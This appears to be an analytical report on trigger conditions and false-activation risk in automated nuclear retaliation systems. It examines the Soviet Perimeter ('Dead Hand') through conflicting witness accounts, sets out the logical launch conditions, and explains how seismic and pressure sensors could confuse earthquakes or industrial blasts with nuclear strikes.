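# Trigger conditions and false activation in automated nuclear retaliation

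## What a retaliation trigger has to decide

An automated retaliation system issues or releases a nuclear launch order when preset conditions hold, without a new decision by the national leadership. It is designed for one situation, a nuclear attack on the country that has killed or completely isolated everyone entitled to order nuclear use. This loss of command is called decapitation. The best-known system built to respond to decapitation is the Soviet Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, it would monitor for a nuclear attack and pass launch authority to a lower-level official if a communications link failed.

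Such a system acts on a trigger condition, the full set of conditions that must hold before it releases the order. Each measurable sign in that set, such as ground shock, light, radiation, air pressure or a silent communication line, is an indicator. Humans arm the system beforehand by switching the trigger on, usually in a crisis. A few sensors, a timer and a fixed rule would be enough to build it, without artificial intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. The agreement is nonbinding and might not cover a trigger made of relays and timers.

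A state might want its retaliation to survive decapitation because a threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker cannot cancel it by killing a few people first. An enemy who thinks a handful of warheads on the capital would leave the missiles without orders has a reason to aim there. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) offers this reasoning as a possible explanation for North Korea's recent moves to delegate nuclear command.

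Automation is only one way to prepare for the loss of ground command centers. The United States keeps backup commanders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of American nuclear command, describes an airborne command post whose senior officer can direct nuclear operations, under classified procedures, if the ground centers stop working. An automated retaliation system has no such officer, so its designers need a substitute for the officer's judgment.

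### How the trigger differs from early warning

Most of the famous nuclear false alarms came from early-warning systems, which do a different job from retaliation triggers. They detect missiles in flight. In the American network that Hays describes, infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars track the missiles, and the rules call for confirmation by two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. The warning goes to people, who can doubt it, but an intercontinental attack may leave them only 15 to 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched one only minutes.

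A retaliation trigger operates after impact. Its sensors detect explosions, and the rest of its equipment detects when the command posts have gone silent. The United States already has nuclear detonation detectors, mostly on its GPS satellites.

Waiting for impact guards against false missile alarms, because a missile that does not exist cannot detonate. Soviet procedure used this safeguard. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the leadership could respond to a missile alarm by sending a "preliminary command", which made the launch network physically able to carry an order. The command center of the General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. Only then could the leadership order a launch, and it could still decide not to.

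An incident on January 13, 1978 shows how much margin for error this left. During a senior party official's visit to a radar site in the Far East, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center. The early-warning army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the projected impact. If nobody had canceled it, the absence of any impact would have shown that the alarm was false about seven minutes later.

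If a retaliation trigger's sensors wrongly register nuclear explosions while the communication lines happen to be silent, the system has no later event to wait for, because it treats the explosions themselves as confirmation. An early-warning officer could survive the same kind of sensor error by waiting to see whether any explosions followed, but for a retaliation trigger the sensor reading is the last check.

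Launch policies differ in the same way. A state that launches on warning fires based on missile detection alone. A state that launches under attack waits for the first detonations, and one that rides out the attack absorbs all of it before retaliating. Hays notes that the United States is deliberately vague about its own policy. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.

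### The claims behind a launch order

A launch order from an automated retaliation system rests on several claims, all of which must be true. One can judge a proposed trigger by listing these claims and asking which instrument, if any, measures each. Instruments can detect an explosion, locate it, and estimate its yield (the energy it released, in kilotons or megatons of TNT).

| Claim | Indicator that stands in for it | What the indicator leaves open |
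|---|---|---|
| An explosion occurred | Ground shock, air pressure | Earthquakes and industrial blasts also produce them |
| The explosion was nuclear | Light, radiation | Other sources of light and radiation; sensor faults |
| It was on home territory | Positions of the sensors that respond, and arrival times | A nuclear test at home, or an explosion just across the border |
| It was a hostile act and not an accident | **No sensor.** Designers can substitute a count of explosions | One accidental detonation looks like one hostile detonation |
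| A known enemy carried it out | **No sensor.** Designers can substitute missile tracks, or a target list fixed in advance | Explosions carry no information about who fired |
| The attack is large enough to answer | Number of explosions and their estimated yield | How large is "large enough", which is a political choice |
| The leaders are dead or cut off for good | Silent lines to the command posts, for a set time | Broken equipment; leaders who have moved; repairs under way |
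| No lawful successor can command | **No sensor.** Designers can substitute the absence of a valid order from any listed post | Successors who are alive, entitled to command, and not on a monitored line |

Every indicator in the middle column can be set off by look-alike events, meaning events other than a nuclear attack. Some look-alike events set off more than one indicator. A severe earthquake shakes the ground sensors and may also cut the cables to the capital, so the tremor and the loss of contact seem to confirm each other. Engineers call such an event a common cause. Because one event can set off several indicators, their agreement is weaker evidence of an attack than it appears.

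The claims also limit one another. Since all of them must hold, the conclusion as a whole can be no more probable than the least probable claim in it:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) \le \min_i P(A_i)$$

Suppose sensors make it 99.9% certain that nuclear explosions have occurred on home territory, but there is only a 60% chance that no lawful successor can command. The full case for launching without human orders is then at most 60% likely to be sound, and doubling the number of explosion sensors would not raise that limit. Proposals for better detectors therefore address only the upper part of the table, which is probably easier.

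### The claims that no instrument measures

A warhead that detonates by accident, possibly one of the country's own, produces the same shock and flash as an enemy warhead of equal yield exploding in the same place. Podvig recounts that in September 1977 a crew at Vilyuchinsk in Kamchatka damaged a nuclear-armed missile while loading it onto a submarine. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed in the water undamaged. There was no nuclear explosion, but the accident shows that a country's live warheads can be caught in fires on its own territory.

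Human leaders can deal with this ambiguity by considering the scale of the apparent attack. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov reasoned similarly in September 1983, when a satellite system indicated several missile launches from the United States. He judged the alarm false partly because he expected a real American attack to involve more missiles.

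To dismiss small attacks as probable accidents, a machine has to count warheads. But a strike meant to kill the leadership may need very few, so this rule would also dismiss some of the attacks that the system exists to answer.

Identifying the attacker is no easier. Early-warning tracks can suggest where a missile came from, if the trigger receives them and they are correct (the false data of 1978 pointed to China). Without tracks, the designers have to guess the attacker in advance when they load the list of targets. That guess may be reasonable for a country with one nuclear-armed enemy, but a country with two or three could destroy cities in a state that had done nothing.

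A silent line to the leaders is evidence about the leaders themselves only under further assumptions, because the line may have failed. Deciding that contact is lost for good also requires predicting that it will not return in an hour or a day. Sensors cannot confirm that prediction in advance, so the designers have to choose how long the system waits.

Before a trigger can be designed to detect decapitation, someone has to list the people whose loss would count. This is a legal question about succession, and the rules behind such a list can be obscure. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone; the conference call that preceded a decision is believed to have also included the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff. In the American arrangement, an officer in an aircraft could hold valid launch authority even if communication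 from the capital had stopped.

Each British prime minister leaves "letters of last resort" with the captains of the Trident submarines, with instructions to follow if all communications are lost. A British captain could therefore have lawful orders, possibly orders not to fire, even after losing all contact with London. A trigger that treated silence as the absence of command would be wrong in that case.

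The list of claims also helps interpret triggers that governments announce. International Business Times UK's *Launch to Whom?* quotes a North Korean provision under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if enemy attacks endanger the command-and-control system over the country's nuclear forces. The provision requires only an enemy attack that threatens command, so a conventional raid on a command bunker would satisfy it, even if the raid were small and the leader survived.

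*North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that such a raid killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, when Israel struck Tehran during a joint operation with the United States. A country can lose its leader without suffering a nuclear attack, so a trigger needs separate evidence of each.

However, it is doubtful how much of this North Korea has automated. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) analyzes the constitutional text that South Korea released in May. Under Article 89, it finds, Kim Jong Un *may* delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the people of the Nuclear Forces Command. 38 North also thinks it highly probable that nothing has changed in practice, since a 2022 law already provided for devolved authority. North Korea published its constitution online in November 2026, and *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists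 Kim's strengthened authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes. On this evidence, the press exaggerates when it calls the arrangement a "dead man's switch".

### False activation and missed attack

A trigger can fail in two ways. In a false activation, also called a spurious activation, the system acts when a nuclear attack and decapitation have not both occurred. In a missed attack, it fails to act when both have. A false activation can therefore happen during a real attack. Suppose a warhead hits the capital, but the president is alive and in touch with the forces over a line that the system does not monitor. If the system launches, the activation is false because there was no decapitation.

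American doctrine has an older term for the same tension, the "always/never rule," which Hays sets out. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order. A missed attack defeats the purpose of the "always" half, and a false activation breaks the "never" half. Hays also distinguishes fail-safe mechanisms, which prevent accidental or unauthorized use, from fail-deadly ones, which guarantee retaliation even after the loss of the leadership and its command posts. An automated retaliation system is fail-deadly. Because loss of contact counts toward launching, some ordinary breakdowns push the system toward launch, whereas in most safety equipment a broken wire stops the machine.

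Designers must choose how many explosions the trigger condition requires, and this choice is the simplest example of how reducing one error increases the other. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that analysts imagine 100 versions of a real decapitating attack. A single weapon explodes on home territory in 10 of them, two or three explode in 15, four to nine in 25, and ten or more in 50. Suppose also that over the system's working life its sensors will wrongly register nuclear explosions on 20 occasions: a single explosion 16 times, two or three explosions three times, and four to nine explosions once.

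| Explosions required | False readings that pass (of 20) | Real attacks missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |

With a threshold of two explosions instead of four, the trigger detects 15 more of the hypothetical attacks but also accepts three more false readings. No row of the table minimizes both errors, so the choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other. A false reading that meets the threshold does not cause a launch by itself, because the silence condition must also hold, but it leaves that condition as the only remaining barrier.

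The two columns count different kinds of things, though. The 20 false readings would all happen during the system's lifetime, while the 100 attacks are alternative versions of one event that may never happen. An event's base rate is how often it happens, regardless of what any sensor reads. Nuclear decapitation has never happened, whereas earthquakes and power cuts happen every year. A trigger will therefore spend nearly all of its armed life, and quite possibly all of it, in conditions where false activation is the only error it can make.

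The zero in the bottom row is also somewhat suspect. A higher threshold protects against events that resemble a small attack, but even a threshold of a hundred explosions would not protect against a fault that makes the system report a large one. Training data caused something close to this in an early-warning system in 1978, as did the training tape that generated a false warning of a Soviet attack at the North American air defense command in 1979.

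## The Soviet Perimeter system and its written conditions

The Soviet Union built Perimeter around rockets that broadcast launch orders by radio. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a volume that Pavel Podvig edited for MIT Press in 2001, these command rockets would take off once the system's command post had received the appropriate command. They would then broadcast the launch order and the authorization codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, so missiles could launch even if an attack had cut every other communication link to them. Silo missiles could launch without any action by their duty crews, and submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal as well.

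The main accounts agree that Perimeter delivers an order to the missiles largely automatically, but they disagree about where the order comes from. Perimeter is a backup radio system if people at a command post send the order, and an automated retaliation system if equipment sends it after reading sensors. Popular accounts of the "Dead Hand" often don't distinguish between the two.

### The three conditions

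Soviet command was so centralized that an attack on the central command post and the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation. According to the chapter, the system therefore allowed a command center to launch without a direct order from the supreme commander, the national leader in his role as head of the armed forces, if three conditions held:

1. The equipment of the command system confirms that it has no communications with the supreme commander.
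2. A detection system records nuclear explosions on national territory. It apparently includes seismic detectors and detectors of other effects of a nuclear explosion.
3. The supreme commander has already authorized this kind of retaliation, in an order to the central or the reserve command center.

The center could then launch with its own authorizing codes. With $S$ for the silence of the supreme commander, $E$ for the recorded explosions and $A$ for the advance authorization, the rule is:

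$$S \land E \land A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the command center may launch}$$

A fully automated version could have the same conditions, with "launches" in place of "may launch". A list of conditions by itself is therefore not evidence that a system is automated.

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, is another important source for the conditions. Podvig, citing Yarynich's 2003 book, describes a reserve command post that would have to confirm nuclear explosions and establish the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. This is stricter than the 2001 list. If the supreme commander were dead and the General Staff's post intact, that post could launch under the 2001 conditions, but a reserve post could not launch under the stricter rule. The two versions may describe the launch rights of different posts.

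As a series of if-then steps, the reserve post's procedure would look roughly like this:

1. If the supreme commander has not given authorization in advance, the post cannot launch.
2. If he has, the post watches for nuclear explosions on national territory. Without them, it does nothing.
3. If explosions have occurred and the leaders or the General Staff's central post can still communicate, the decision stays with them, and they may decide not to retaliate.
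4. If explosions have occurred and contact with both has ended, the post may launch.

A surviving line thus blocks the reserve post, however many explosions the sensors record. A line under attack may drop out for a minute and come back, so someone has to decide how long it must be down before it counts as lost. The 2001 conditions don't specify this time. A short wait could give the reserve post the right to launch while the General Staff is still switching to a spare cable, and a long one risks the post being destroyed before it can act.

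The advance authorization could also be given by mistake or not given in time. The 2001 chapter suggests that the supreme commander would probably give it at the same time as the preliminary command, which makes the launch network able to carry an order. Podvig observes that the threshold for the preliminary command is not prohibitively high because the command does not launch anything. A false missile alarm might therefore persuade the leaders to issue it, and one of the three conditions would then be met by mistake. In a surprise attack, the leaders might die before authorizing anything, leaving the reserve post with no right to respond.

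The three conditions also do not include a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. In normal Soviet procedure, according to the chapter, the supreme commander could issue a launch order only after the system had sent this signal, which required confirmation by radar. If the omission is accurate, a command center could launch on the evidence of explosion detectors and silent lines, without separate evidence that any missile had been in flight.

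The conditions also do not establish who attacked, or whether the event was an attack rather than an accident, except insofar as the supreme commander had a particular enemy in mind when he gave the authorization. The 2001 list concerns contact with only one man, so on a literal reading, a lawful successor who was alive and on another line would not prevent a launch.

### The rejected stop-order version

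The original plan for Perimeter was more dangerous. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could activate the system at the first signs of a nuclear attack, before any detonation. If the command station then received no order to stop its "combat algorithm" within a certain time, the command rockets would launch automatically and transmit the order to retaliate.

The stop-order design would appeal to a leader facing an uncertain missile alarm, who otherwise has to choose between launching on what may be a false signal and waiting until he may no longer be able to launch. He could activate Perimeter and wait, then cancel if the alarm proved false. If the alarm was real and he died, nobody would cancel and the rockets would launch.

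The rule, as described, needs no explosion detectors at all. With $A$ now standing for the supreme commander's activation of the system:

$$A \land (\text{no valid stop order within time } T) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{launch}$$

According to the chapter, automatic operation was rejected in the decision to deploy Perimeter because the algorithm might prove impossible to stop, which made it potentially dangerous. The chapter does not specify what would have prevented a stop order from working. A broken link to the command station, a wrong code, a fault in the station, or a conventional raid that killed the people entitled to cancel would each have done so. Any of these failures would cause a launch under automatic operation, although it would tend to prevent one in an ordinary chain of command.

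Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the stop order. Suppose that leaders activate the system ten times on false alarms, and that each time there is a 1% chance that the stop order fails. The chance of at least one false activation is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If the rule also required recorded explosions, and the detectors wrongly recorded them in one such episode in a thousand, the figure would drop to about 0.01%, assuming the two failures are independent. They might well not be, since an earthquake that disturbs the detectors can also break the link. Still, the comparison suggests why a rule based on silence alone is so much worse than one that also requires evidence of an attack.

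By all indications, according to the chapter, the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in a configuration that allowed this automatic launch.

### What the witnesses described

In the early 1990s, John Hines and other American researchers working under a Pentagon contract interviewed Soviet officers and weapons designers about the Cold War. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compiles the interview records. Several interviewees talked about an automatic system called the Dead Hand, and their accounts conflict.

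General-Colonel Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems, made the strongest claim. In December 1992 he told Hines that a system was in place "right now" that would automatically launch all the remaining missiles, even if an attack destroyed every nuclear command center and killed every leader. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure from a blast) would trigger it. Several command rockets, in silos built to withstand 240 kilograms per square centimeter, would then send launch codes to the missiles without anyone having to push a button.

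The interviewer asked whether something like an earthquake could trigger the system by accident. Korobushin answered that the system was not on and would be activated only during a crisis. This reply is slightly odd, because he could have said that an earthquake does not normally produce radioactivity and so would not set off the combination of sensors he had listed. Perhaps he saw the need to switch the system on as the real protection, or perhaps the design also had seismic sensors, which other witnesses mention. Either way, his reply does not address an earthquake during a crisis.

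A crisis could also last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who took part in the same conversation, said that his department considered the early 1980s a crisis period, "a pre-wartime period", and organized night shifts so that someone was always on duty.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, the designer of the trigger and a former deputy director of a central research institute of the missile industry, contradicted Korobushin. Hines and colleagues record him saying that he and his subordinates had designed the Dead Hand with seismic, light and radiation sensors, which would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute accepted the concept, as did Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected the design on Korobushin's recommendation, evidently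 after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said the trigger mechanism "was never realized."

If Surikov was right, the general who told Hines that the automatic system existed was the same man who had advised against building it.

Kataev gave his own fuller account in June 1993, which appears in OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, another compilation of the Hines interviews. He described two ways of launching the command rockets. In one, the leaders decide to launch and use the rockets because too little time remains before impact for the normal procedure. In the other, the Dead Hand, a decision maker at the center unblocks a "no-fire" mechanism, which hands control to local automatic triggers, one for each command rocket. Light, seismic shock, radiation or "atmospheric density" from a nuclear strike would set off the sensors, and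 the local rocket would take off and launch its own cluster of missiles.

This design would make false activation easier in two respects. First, Kataev did not mention any check for silent lines. He said all the decision makers were basically expected to be dead when the rockets fired, but he described nothing that would stop the rockets if the leaders were alive. Second, having a separate trigger at each rocket creates more opportunities for failure. If each of ten triggers had, for illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, and they failed independently, the chance of at least one firing wrongly would be about 1%. Launching a single cluster by mistake would be less serious than launching the whole arsenal, but it would still be a nuclear attack.

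General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its basic strategy manual. The record of his December 1992 interview is probably more reliable than those of the other interviews, because Hines and colleagues prepared it from an audio tape and the others from notes. Danilevich said that Soviet engineers first worked on preventing unauthorized launches and then on guaranteeing that a launch would happen. They sent commands over many channels, by telephone and radio, and later added the rockets. He said a rocket would launch only after a hit had occurred and seismic activity showed that it was massive.

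Danilevich compared the system to the American Emergency Rocket Communications System, which also put a transmitter on a missile. When the interviewer pointed out that a person had to push a button to launch the American rocket, Danilevich said "that's right". He may also have been referring to the Soviet system, although the description above makes it sound automatic.

He was much clearer about a machine that would guarantee retaliation after the loss of the leadership. Such ideas existed in both countries, he said, but "automation is automation", and the system could cause an accidental nuclear war. The Soviet side rejected the idea and did not develop it in practice. He also thought the need had passed. Modern early warning and missiles that could launch within seconds gave a group of leaders time to confer, and mobile and submarine-based missiles would survive an attack in any case. Planners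 thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage.

An account from outside this set of interviews connects the system to an actual test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details. Bruce Blair was then at the Brookings Institution. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair explained them as an exercise of the doomsday system, which ran in this order:

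1. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes and allowed the station to work autonomously.
2. The station sent the launch order to an SS-20 rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space.
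4. One SS-18 left its silo and flew toward a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

In a real war, Blair wrote, electronic devices would detect that contact with the General Staff had ended and that nuclear weapons had exploded nearby. The equipment would then compose the launch order and send it through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away. A small team would have to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else was automated.

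The flights are good evidence that the chain from the radio station to the missile worked, but weak evidence about the trigger. No nuclear attack was under way that day, so something else must have started the sequence. The flight paths would have looked the same whether a person or a simulated sensor signal started it.

Blair also pointed out that American commanders had long held authority to retaliate under similar conditions, namely loss of contact with the national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Conditions like Perimeter's can be written for either a human commander or a machine to apply.

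The table compares the accounts. The question of whether a person has to act concerns the period after someone has armed the system.

| Account | Sensors named | Silence named as a condition? | Person needed to launch? | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Light, radioactivity, overpressure | No | No | Yes, "in place" |
| Danilevich, 1992 | Seismic | No | Apparently yes | Command rockets yes; fully automatic system no |
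| Kataev, 1993 | Light, seismic, radiation, "atmospheric density" | No | No | Implied |
| Surikov, 1993 | Seismic, light, radiation | Leaders dead or unable to communicate | No | No, "never realized" |
| Blair, 1993 | Explosion detectors of unstated type | Yes, with the General Staff | A small team, for mechanical steps | Yes |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, 2001 | Seismic and "other effects" | Yes, with the supreme commander | Yes | Command rockets yes; automatic launch no |
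| Yarynich, 2003, as Podvig cites him | Explosion detectors of unstated type | Yes, with the leadership and the General Staff | Degree of autonomy unknown | Yes, as a reserve command post |

### Weighing the testimony

Nobody in the table denies that the command rockets existed, but they disagree about whether the Soviets had equipment that could issue the order by itself. Korobushin and Kataev described such equipment, while Surikov and Danilevich said that the leadership turned it down. Blair's account falls in between. The small team he described might have had a real power to refuse, or its members might have done little more than act on a signal.

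An internal Central Committee paper from 1985, published by Podvig (2006) in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, is more helpful than any of these recollections. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would activate this system at a moment of crisis, "with a notification to the adversary", presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. The complaint would make little sense if Perimeter could already issue launch orders by itself during the exercise of November 1984. It fits well with Surikov's account, in which Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger no earlier than that autumn.

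Belyakov's paper may also explain Kataev's account. Until 1985 Kataev advised the head of the Central Committee's defense industry department, which seems to be the same body. He may have described a proposal his department favored as one the armed forces had adopted, but this is a guess.

Korobushin's account is harder to dismiss, because he had been in charge of control systems and ought to have known what they did. But he had a reason to overstate. He brought up the Dead Hand when Hines asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that published accounts had linked to early strikes on Soviet leaders. He replied that it "would have been futile", which a Soviet general would want Americans to believe whether or not it was true.

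General-Major Iurii Kirshin told Hines that Korobushin had great technical knowledge but would not necessarily know the context of the orders he carried out, and that Danilevich would be among the best informed on strategy. But Kirshin was answering a question about nuclear doctrine, and technical knowledge is the relevant kind for establishing whether a particular control device existed.

The sources also partly depend on one another. Hines's team tried to question witnesses separately so that they would not influence each other, but the Korobushin interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Korobushin and Kataev, the two witnesses for an automatic trigger, are therefore not fully independent. According to a note in the 2001 chapter, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the most complete description is a 1995 book by Blair, with further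 details from Yarynich and one other analyst. The chapter's agreement with these sources therefore adds little support for their claims.

It seems most likely that the Soviet Union built and tested the command rockets, set conditions under which a reserve post could use them, and kept people in charge of the final step. In the discussion below his 2006 article, Podvig says categorically that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The dates leave slightly more doubt, because a complaint written in 1985 cannot rule out that someone installed an automatic trigger between then and 1992, when Korobushin said it was in place. However, Danilevich said in December 1992 that the Soviet side had not developed the idea in practice, and Surikov said in 1993 that the trigger had never become a reality.

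### What is known of Perimeter today

The few reports on the system's condition since the Cold War do not quite agree. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was devoting lavish resources to modernizing it and kept it on combat alert at all times. The 2001 chapter described a reserve communication channel whose rockets would launch on a human order from the central command center or a reserve one. It also said planners might have reserved a guaranteed-launch function for a superhardened command center that the Soviet Union had begun building inside Yamantau Mountain.

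ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which drew on a journalist's long interviews with Yarynich, reported in 2009 that the system was still in place but on lower alert. This need not contradict Blair, because crews can keep rockets and radios ready while the trigger stays off, as Korobushin said it did outside a crisis.

Podvig's February 2025 paper is more cautious than most press descriptions. He writes that nobody outside the system knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve command post would have in starting a retaliatory strike. He reads Soviet documents as showing that the leaders did not support the fully automatic idea and that the command system has never operated in this mode. Someone in the chain of command would therefore still have to assess the situation before a launch. This is consistent with the War on the Rocks account of Perimeter,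 in which authority passes to a lower-level official. However, the Soviet documents do not cover anything Russia may have installed since.

Russia also amended its doctrine in 2024, adding reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means" to the grounds for nuclear use. A country that intended to fire on warning would have less need for a trigger that requires explosions, but Podvig notes that the wording may serve only to keep an attacker uncertain.

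These accounts do not establish the details most important for judging the trigger's engineering: which sensors, if any, now feed the reserve post, how many explosions they must record, and how long the lines must stay silent. They also leave unclear whether the advance authorization lapses when a crisis ends or stays in force until someone withdraws it. Podvig reports that Soviet designers set a numerical limit on the probability of an unauthorized launch, but that figure was a design requirement, not a measured rate of false activation.

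## Detecting a nuclear strike by ground shock and air pressure

Most accounts that name Perimeter's sensors include seismic ones, and Korobushin listed overpressure. Both kinds of instrument are simple, and neither needs a clear view of the explosion. However, earthquakes, mine blasts, burning ammunition depots and asteroids also shake the ground or the air, sometimes hard enough to resemble a nuclear explosion.

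### How an explosion reaches a seismic station

A bomb that explodes underground pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. The push spreads as a P wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock along its path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other. This mostly generates S waves, which shake the ground sideways and travel more slowly. Explosions and earthquakes also create surface waves, which travel along the ground.

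A seismic station records the ground's movement as these waves arrive one after another. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reproduces travel-time formulas from underground tests at that Arctic site. At a station 200 km away, the P wave would arrive after about 33 seconds and the Lg wave, a slower train of waves confined to the earth's crust, after about 58 seconds. Sound traveling through the air would take about 11 minutes. The station can therefore register an event in about half a minute, but it must record for about a minute before anyone can compare the early and late waves.

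Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains that the original local scale takes the logarithm of the largest movement on the record and corrects it to what a station 100 km from the source would have measured. One unit of magnitude therefore means a tenfold difference in ground movement. Seismologists usually measure nuclear tests by body-wave magnitude, $m_b$, which uses P waves recorded far from the source.

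### From magnitude to yield

Decades of underground testing produced formulas that convert magnitude into yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote one for the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with $Y$ in kilotons:

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

By this formula, a 10-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.2 and a one-megaton explosion 6.7. The constants depend on the rock. At the Nevada Test Site the formula is $m_b = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10} Y$, so a magnitude of 5.2 corresponds to about 38 kilotons there, compared with 10 kilotons in Kazakhstan.

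These formulas hold only for explosions that the surrounding rock contains. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, excluded explosions in cavities and near the surface when deriving a recent version. But an attacker's warheads would mostly explode on the surface or in the air, where most of the energy never enters the ground. As little as 0.1% of a surface explosion's energy can become seismic energy, according to Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues (2021), in *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion*.

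In their 1998 paper, Khalturin and colleagues measure this loss as a "deficit", the gap between an explosion's actual magnitude and the highest magnitude that its yield could produce in hard rock. That upper limit is

$$M_{\max} = 4.64 + 0.73\log_{10} Y$$

Single chemical charges on the open surface fell short of it by an average of just over one unit in the Soviet data, and by about 1.6 units at the White Sands range in New Mexico.

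Air bursts fall much further short. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded its largest bomb, of 50 to 58 megatons, about 4 km above Novaya Zemlya. Extended to that yield, the Semipalatinsk formula predicts a magnitude of about 8. The measured value was only 5.0 to 5.25, according to the 2005 history by Khalturin and colleagues. Anyone who put this value into the formula would conclude that the bomb had a yield of 5 to 12 kilotons, which is thousands of times too low. (USGS's *M 5.8 Nuclear Explosion* lists a higher figure, but on a different scale that does not fit the formula.)

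A smaller air burst can barely register on seismometers. Berezina, Sokolova and colleagues studied old paper seismograms from Central Asian stations in *Features of the Wave Pattern of Historical Atmospheric Nuclear Explosions*. A 12-kiloton explosion 660 meters above the Semipalatinsk site in November 1962 had a regional magnitude of 2.8. The same bomb in a sealed tunnel should have reached about 5.3.

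### How often the ground shakes this hard

According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, test-ban negotiators initially wanted magnitude-yield formulas partly to estimate how many earthquakes a year would be at least as large as an explosion of a chosen yield. Such earthquakes could cause false alarms, so the same estimate is useful for judging a retaliation trigger.

About 1,500 earthquakes a year worldwide reach magnitude 5, and the count rises about tenfold for each unit the threshold drops. A country with 2% of the world's earthquakes would record about 30 a year at magnitude 5 or above, 300 at magnitude 4 or above, and 3,000 at magnitude 3 or above. A threshold of 5 might barely detect a 50-megaton air burst. Detecting a 12-kiloton air burst would require a threshold below 3, and more than eight earthquakes a day would exceed it.

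Miners and builders also set off large explosions. Khalturin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that industry set off a few hundred blasts a year of more than a kiloton, and thousands between 100 and 1,000 tons. Most barely register on distant seismic stations, because miners usually split the charge and fire the parts with short delays between them. At Zhuhai in China, engineers used 11,120 tons of explosive to level a hilltop for an airport. The blast had a magnitude of 3.1, about the same as a single well-buried 9-ton charge in Kazakhstan.

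Designers could prevent most false alarms from earthquakes by setting each sensor to respond only to violent local shaking, regardless of the earthquake's magnitude. Small or distant earthquakes would then not trigger the sensor, but a strong one nearby still would. Each sensor would also cover only a small area, so an attack that landed between sensors would go undetected.

### Separating explosions from earthquakes

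Seismologists have good methods for telling an underground test from an earthquake, but these mostly rely on features of a buried explosion, some of which an air burst lacks. A trigger that used one of these methods might therefore fail to identify an air burst.

Depth is the most intuitive way to tell an earthquake from an explosion. Many earthquakes start far deeper than any drill can reach, so a deep source cannot be a bomb. Measuring depth quickly requires several stations, preferably including one almost directly above the source, and an error of a few kilometers would make a shallow earthquake look like a surface explosion. For an air burst, the stations would have to place the source above the ground. The USGS entry for the 1961 bomb gives a depth of minus 4 km, but it takes the location from the published history of the test rather than from seismic readings.

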